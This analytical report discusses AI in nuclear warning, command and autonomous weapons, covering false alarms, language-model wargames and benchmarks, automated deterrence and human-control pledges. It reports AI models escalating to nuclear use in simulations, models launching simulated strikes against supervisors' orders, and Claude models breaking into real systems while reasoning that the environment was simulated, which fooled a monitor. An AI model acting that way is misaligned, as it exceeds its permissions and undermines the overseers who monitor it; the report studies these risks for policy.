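States often test missiles and launch satellites, so a program can learn from many examples of launches. But for training data on fighting nuclear wars, "there is none", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Designers would have to use simulated attacks instead, which could make a program especially easy to fool with an exercise. The test data that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 were just what a program trained this way would have learned to recognise.

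Agahi adds that a program may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a threat. In 1995, better rocket recognition would not have given the Russian radar crew the information in the missing Norwegian letter.

An enemy might also try to deceive the sensors, and AI Frontiers warns that it has been very hard to make AI robust against deliberate deception. An attacker would want real missiles to look harmless, but Schwartz and Horowitz raise the opposite danger, that a hostile state or group might hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies. Decoys can fool people and older computers too, but engineers can check a written rule for gaps much more easily than a rule that a program has derived from millions of examples.

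The same opacity makes it hard for a crew to question a result. In 1979 and 1980, officers resolved the alarms by checking the raw sensor data. If a fused display replaced those data, a crew would have only the machine's conclusion, and automation bias would be harder to resist. To address this, the Pentagon's request requires transparent reasoning, a record of where the data came from and a confidence score. The score is the weakest of these safeguards. A score of 95% is reliable only if about 95% of the alarms with that score are real, and nobody can check this because no real nuclear attack has ever triggered a warning system.

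### One model, two channels

Using the same AI model to interpret several sensors would undermine dual phenomenology. Suppose one model reads both the satellite and radar data, and cuts the satellites' false alarms from three a year to 0.3. In 5% of the remaining false alarms, the same error makes it misread the radar data too. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example.

| | Separate processing | One AI model for both sensors |
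|---|---|---|
| Satellite false alarms | 3 a year | 0.3 a year |
| False alarms that radar appears to confirm | One in about 330 years | One in about 65 years |
| Chance that a confirmed alarm is genuine, calm day | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a confirmed alarm is genuine, crisis day | 99% | 96% |

The staff would see far fewer alarms and have good reason to trust the system more, but the most dangerous false alarms would be five times as common. With these numbers, the shared model would make confirmed false alarms rarer only if fewer than about 0.9% of its satellite false alarms also affected the radar channel, and nobody knows the real percentage. Two separate models might also share errors if their designers had trained them on the same simulated attacks.

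### Payne's simulated crises

The evidence on AI as an adviser comes mostly from games and questionnaires. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

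Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5–15% chance of accidentally turning into something more severe, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

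| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures in the last column represent only three cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose full-scale war. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" in one game and an "expanded nuclear campaign" in the other, and the accident rule escalated both to full-scale war.

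No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it was far more willing to escalate. Payne suggests that its training had set a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure could overcome. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the results cannot fully separate the two effects.

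Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but this probably overstates how often a model used a nuclear weapon. The count covers every action above a certain point on the scale, including strategic nuclear threats. In one game, Claude's reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough gain won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose full-scale war in the same turn, so a side that launched an all-out attack alone could win. One of the two leader roles also specified a high tolerance for risk. Some of the escalation may therefore have been good strategy under the game's artificial rules.

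### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether extra sentences stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. They put every version to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

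In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of them it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Reducing the randomness would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better.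 Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The country affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, while the extra sentences raised a model's share by at most eight percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect real policies rather than bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and the models sometimes cited a country's actual policy in their reasons.

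### What the tests say about real advice

Language models look much more cautious in the benchmark than in Payne's games, partly because a game offers many chances to escalate. A model that makes a nuclear threat in 8% of its decisions, about the lowest rate in the benchmark, would make at least one threat in 71% of 15-turn games if each decision were independent. The rules of Payne's game and the different versions of Claude and Gemini probably explain some of the remaining difference.

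Other studies have found escalation. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which all five language models tested tended to escalate, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

These results are good evidence that advice can depend on which model a staff officer uses, how the officer describes the deadline, and even whether the officer asks twice. They are much weaker evidence of what a leader would do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, and officers would review its output. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

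Neither test measured how well a model distinguishes a false alarm from an attack, which was the main problem in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The benchmark has no correct answers, and Payne scored the models on winning. A model that was cautious in both tests could still misread sensor data.

Jensen and colleagues worry that officers might gradually come to regard nuclear threats as normal if planning tools regularly list them as options. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

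### Would an automated threat be more credible?

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are often hard to make believable, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. In *Out of the Loop*, an early version of *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a machine could make such threats believable, since it would launch regardless of the consequences. They compare automating the launch to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

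The experiment used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. The experiment therefore tested whether automation helps an aggressor, not whether it helps a state deter a nuclear attack on itself.

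| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the British public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | 117 members of the UK Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO intervenes | Yes, by 12 points | Yes, by 13 points | No; about 39% either way |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

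The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence for the other two groups in case it was too strong. Automation made the threat more credible to the public, but its effect on their willingness to back down was less clear. Among politicians, the effect on willingness to back down was clearer than the effect on credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study cannot show which explanation is right.

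*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and discusses the problem of bluffing. The study's participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because showing its code to an enemy might expose a weakness. It could also gain some of the benefit by lying.

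If the threat is real, the loss of control that makes it credible also makes it dangerous. In every false alarm from 1979 to 1995, several people would have had to make a mistake before anyone launched a weapon. An automated system could launch after a single mistake. The trigger in the Estonian scenario is also broad, since a sensor might register an exercise or a passing aircraft as an attack. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down, and an error in either system could start a nuclear war.

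### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

In 1979 officers briefly mistook a simulation for a real attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the reverse error in four incidents in which the AI company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

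In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When the researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

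Anthropic first reported in July that the model had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September the company considered this too generous and concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. One finding supports this view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding steps, the copies were much more likely to identify them as signs of a real system.

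The comparison with 1979 does not fit every incident. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. None of the models had anything to do with nuclear weapons, and they ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

The incidents show that a false starting assumption can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. A warning program trained only on tests and simulated attacks might treat a real attack as another test, or an exercise as an attack. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A second AI system would be just as poor a check on a missile warning if it relied on the first system's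 explanation instead of the sensor data.

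## What would keep human judgement effective in nuclear and autonomous systems?

Seven of the nine nuclear states have responded to worries about AI with some form of promise to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea. The promises differ in how much of the chain from sensor to weapon they cover. This matters because the false alarms from 1960 to 1995 all came from wrong or missing information, and none involved an automated launch attempt.

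### What governments have promised

| Statement | Key wording | Does it cover the information reaching the leader? | Does it cover carrying out the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if "critical" | Yes |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Not mentioned |
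| US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Yes |
| Pakistan, in a submission to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| China, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility"; weapons stay "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Not mentioned | Yes, for the weapons |
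| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Unclear | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these texts bans AI from nuclear command. In June 2022, Britain promised human political control of its weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", wording that allows for such use.

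The 2022 joint pledge extends furthest back along the chain from warning to launch, because a satellite report that persuades a president to launch is surely critical to informing the decision. But the three governments did not list which actions are critical. One of them could treat software that sorts radar tracks as routine, even though the false alarms of June 1980 came from equipment that only relayed messages.

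The American wording has also changed slightly. The Biden administration's 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The Trump administration's 2026 version drops those words and adds "in all cases". Read strictly, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while the newer one might require only one person somewhere between the satellite and the president. The drafters may have intended no change, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as reaffirming the earlier promise.

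Section 1638 protects the human role only in the last stage of the launch process, where AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. Like the Biden–Xi statement, it would let software do the whole assessment of an attack.

China's statement has a different gap. A leader can be responsible for a launch without having understood the evidence for it, and the aim of preventing unauthorised actions does not cover an authorised launch based on a false warning. Russia describes its statement as existing practice. It also opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define the phrase. That objection is fair, but the phrase Russia uses, "decisive role", is no clearer.

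Pakistan supports the phrase that Russia rejects. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the wording about informing and executing decisions. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by China, Russia or India.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, urging the nuclear states to publish policies keeping any command system that uses AI "subject to human control and oversight". This would cover the warning software as well as the launch order, but the resolution is not binding. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, notes that the original 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear decisions, but the current version does not.

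### Why approval may be enough to comply

Suppose a program combines the sensor data and displays a warning that an attack is under way. A duty officer, who sees only this warning and has 20 seconds to respond, presses a button to confirm it. This arguably satisfies even the 2022 pledge, because a person took part in informing the decision.

The value of that approval depends on whether the officer can tell real alarms from false ones. In the earlier example of a crisis day, about 11% of satellite alarms were real. If the officer approves 99% of the real alarms and 97% of the false ones, an approved alarm is still only about 11% likely to be real. If the officer can check the sensor data, and approves 99% of the real alarms but only 10% of the false ones, that likelihood rises to 54%.

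In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams asks what meaningful control amounts to if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to.

Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a state was keeping its promise. They can count missile silos by satellite, but control rooms that look identical can run different software, which a state could replace within minutes. Militaries are unlikely to let inspectors study the software, because the inspectors might learn how to fool it. Even full access to the code would not show how carefully an officer reads the screen on a night shift.

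Promises about hardware are somewhat easier to check. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, Kahn (2022) proposed that the nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The US Air Force has said that its B-21 bomber, which may be able to fly without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only with people aboard, but the bomber would look the same from a distance with or without a crew. Under Kahn's proposal, Russia would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone it has been developing.

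Kahn also wanted a joint declaration on human control, and argued that the nuclear powers would give up nothing by making one because they all kept people in the launch process anyway. This makes the declaration easy to sign, but a signature is therefore weak evidence of how a state will behave when automation becomes tempting. In 2022 Kahn could still write that no country used machine learning in nuclear warning or command. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". That mission includes much besides warning, so the remark does not prove that AI is used to assess missile alarms.

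### Better evidence for the people who decide

The measure best supported by the record is to keep at least two sensor channels separate until they reach the officers who assess them. The system can still use AI. In the earlier example, where one AI model read both the satellite and radar data, radar appeared to confirm a false alarm about once in 65 years. If a separate program read the radar data and the two made independent errors, this would happen about once in 3,300 years.

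Separate channels cost more because they need their own software, test data and specialists. They can also disagree during a real attack, and officers might then spend scarce minutes deciding which to believe. This is partly why armed forces prefer a single fused picture. But they can keep the separate channels alongside the fused picture, so the objection to separate channels is mostly about expense and training.

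Kimball proposes a physical "firebreak", with no connection between AI used for warning and the systems that launch weapons. He would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. A firebreak would guard well against a program that launches weapons by itself, but much less well against a mistaken assessment, because a person would pass the mistake on to those who control the weapons. A firebreak would have changed nothing in the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995.

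Displays of raw data and uncertainty let an officer compare the machine's conclusion with what the sensors detected, as Strategic Air Command staff did in November 1979. Kimball reports a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, that software which merges many sources "may create false confidence".

Sensor data takes attention to interpret. Few people can read raw infrared data, and a president certainly cannot do so in a one-minute briefing. More information on the screen may not help either, since the air-defence officer on the Vincennes had the airliner's true altitude in front of him and did not look. A useful display would therefore be sparse, and might list only which sensors have detected the missiles, which should have but have not, and which cannot yet. Those facts would have helped in most of the Cold War alarms, and they are easier to trust than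 a confidence score that has never been tested in a real attack.

### Practice, and permission to doubt

As with Patriot, officers would get less practice with faults if the machine were better. Suppose a warning centre has five crews and three serious false alarms a year, so each crew faces one about every 20 months. If AI cut the alarms to 0.3 a year, that interval would grow to about 17 years, longer than most officers would spend in the job.

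Instructors can make up for this by simulating failures, such as a corrupted track, a missing sensor or an AI model that gives wrong answers with high confidence. These exercises take crews and equipment away from other work. They also need a separate simulator because they can lead to false alarms, as test data did at NORAD in 1979 and a drill did in Hawaii in 2018. A more serious objection is that crews who meet a fault in every exercise may learn to dismiss real warnings. Instructors would have to mix faults with realistic attacks and score crews on both accepting false warnings and dismissing real ones.

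A protected right to refuse to fire would remove one of the pressures on the crew. It usually takes the form of a rule that nobody will be penalised for an honest doubt, even if the doubt proves wrong. The obvious objection is that such a right would weaken both deterrence and civilian control of the arsenal.

This objection is strong for launch crews, who know almost nothing about why an order has come. It is much weaker for the officers who assess warnings, because their job is to judge the evidence. They should be allowed to answer "I cannot confirm this" and pass that answer to the next level with their reasons. This would cause some delay in responding to a real attack. There is little direct evidence that protecting officers from blame changes their decisions, but Petrov's reprimand and the Russian radar crew's fear of blame in 1995 are reasons to try it. The protection would do little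 if the system treated an officer's silence as consent.

### Reviews and direct lines

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear systems to find ways they could be used accidentally, mistakenly or without authorisation. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. It recommended coded control for submarine-launched missiles, which the Navy then adopted. Outside reviewers can question habits that insiders no longer notice, and have less reason to blame a single component or a junior employee.

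Williams argues in the NTI article that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also notes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand AI. A good review team would need both kinds of expertise, but few people have the necessary clearances.

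The timing of reviews would also have to change. If a government reviews its systems every five years but updates the software every six months, about nine new versions will enter service between reviews. A major change to a model should trigger at least a limited review. The main objection is that governments will keep the findings secret, so rivals will learn nothing from them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants officers to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Published reports would reveal less than the reviews, but they would give other states something to question.

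Direct lines for asking a rival about an ambiguous launch are inexpensive, and Moscow and Washington have had one since 1963. But a denial is weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny attacking. Specific details are more useful because the other side can check them. If Norway tells Russia that a research rocket is heading for Spitsbergen, a Russian radar crew can compare that with its own track within minutes.

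For the same reason, advance notice of launches is usually more useful than a telephone call after the alarm, provided that it reaches the people monitoring the screens. In a submarine attack, there might be no time for a call. A hotline can still prevent retaliation after an accident, but only if someone uses it promptly. Pakistan says India did not do so in 2022.

More time would make most of these measures work better, which is part of the case for de-alerting and for a delayed response.

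### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on.

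Most of the directive concerns how the Pentagon develops and tests such weapons. They must work as expected in realistic conditions and keep to the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or request further instructions. Operators must be able to understand the controls. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, though the deputy defense secretary may waive this for an urgent military need.

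Some weapons do not need this senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave the least time for a person to intervene. But of the weapons discussed in the previous sections, these have the worst record of mistaken engagements, so training and testing have to provide the protection that the extra approval would have provided.

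The policy is under pressure. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command with tight deadlines will have reasons to interpret the policy's word "appropriate" loosely.

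### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and does not cover nuclear arms. Its review conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a rule that lets any member block a decision.

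The members instead told a group of government experts to write an "instrument" by 2028 and recommend its legal form, leaving open whether it would be binding. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting in March 2027. The fullest account of the decision is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal or decision | Result sought | Deadline | Meeting days |
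|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Chair of the conference committee | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a voluntary text at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. Both points are reasonable, but governments can abandon a voluntary promise as quickly as they adopt it. A binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it, and the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

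Many states support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which according to Jurist includes states that are only open to negotiating. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority to act, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine states that abstained. After the Geneva conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

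The conference endorsed principles that the experts had agreed in September. States should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and limit their targets, area and period of operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop the weapons. States should also guard against automation bias, and they cannot shift responsibility to a machine. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross objected that the principles mostly restate existing law and include no ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although such a ban had broad support.

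### How far the nuclear analogy holds

A decision to use nuclear weapons would be rare and irreversible, and a few people at the top of a state would make it. They can often wait, as long as enough of their forces would survive an attack. An air-defence crew may have to decide many times a day whether to fire, and if it waits too long, people on its own side die.

If 60 attack drones will reach a base in three minutes and one officer needs ten seconds to judge each of them, the officer can approve 18 interceptions, leaving 42 drones unengaged. Three officers could approve 54 if they never hesitated and never chose the same target. Requiring a person to approve every shot would therefore lead to deaths, whereas a president usually loses much less by waiting for radar confirmation. Seeking permission from the top, as in nuclear command, would be even worse, as the Air Force's restriction on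 Patriot would have been if Iraq had fired more missiles.

Frequent use also lets investigators learn from mistakes. If a defensive weapon engages 10,000 targets a year and one engagement in 1,000 is a mistake, investigators have ten errors a year to study, and they can measure whether a new version makes fewer. Nobody can measure an AI system's error rate in nuclear war this way, so the case for trusting automation can be much stronger in air defence, as long as conditions stay close to those in which the error rate was measured.

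Autonomous weapons also have uses other than urgent defence. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which planners have time to study a target, from dynamic targeting, in which a target appears late and may soon be gone. Sending a drone to destroy a known building is deliberate targeting. In such cases waiting may do little harm, so the argument that humans are too slow does not justify removing them. According to Digital Watch, most governments in the UN talks also agree that human control must include more than a chance to abort at the last moment. People exercise much of that control earlier, when they choose the targets and set the limits of an operation.

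The always/never dilemma applies almost unchanged to a drone that loses its radio link. If the drone needs permission to attack, an enemy can disarm it by jamming, but if it can attack without permission, its commander has in effect predelegated the decision and cannot withdraw that authority when the situation changes. Limits on targets, area and time reduce the danger, since a drone that may attack only armoured vehicles in one valley for 20 minutes has fewer chances to do harm than one without those limits.

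Common-cause failure may matter even more for autonomous weapons than for missile warning, because 1,000 drones running the same faulty software may all make the same mistake within minutes, while a tired soldier makes one mistake at a time. Human supervisors would have little chance of stopping each drone separately. Commanders could release new software to a few weapons at a time and keep a switch that halts the whole group, though an enemy might try to use it.

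Designers also need to decide what an autonomous weapon does when its operator does nothing, and the answer need not be the same as for nuclear launch systems. Firing by default may be sensible for a ship in empty waters with missiles seconds away. It is dangerous near an airport, where most aircraft are harmless and failing to veto an attack can kill hundreds of people.

Kimball warns that an autonomous conventional weapon might provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking sites linked to a state's nuclear forces. The weapon's owner might not know that a radar or command post served both conventional and nuclear forces. Near such targets, the weapon should follow the nuclear rule and fire only if a person with independent information has decided that it should.
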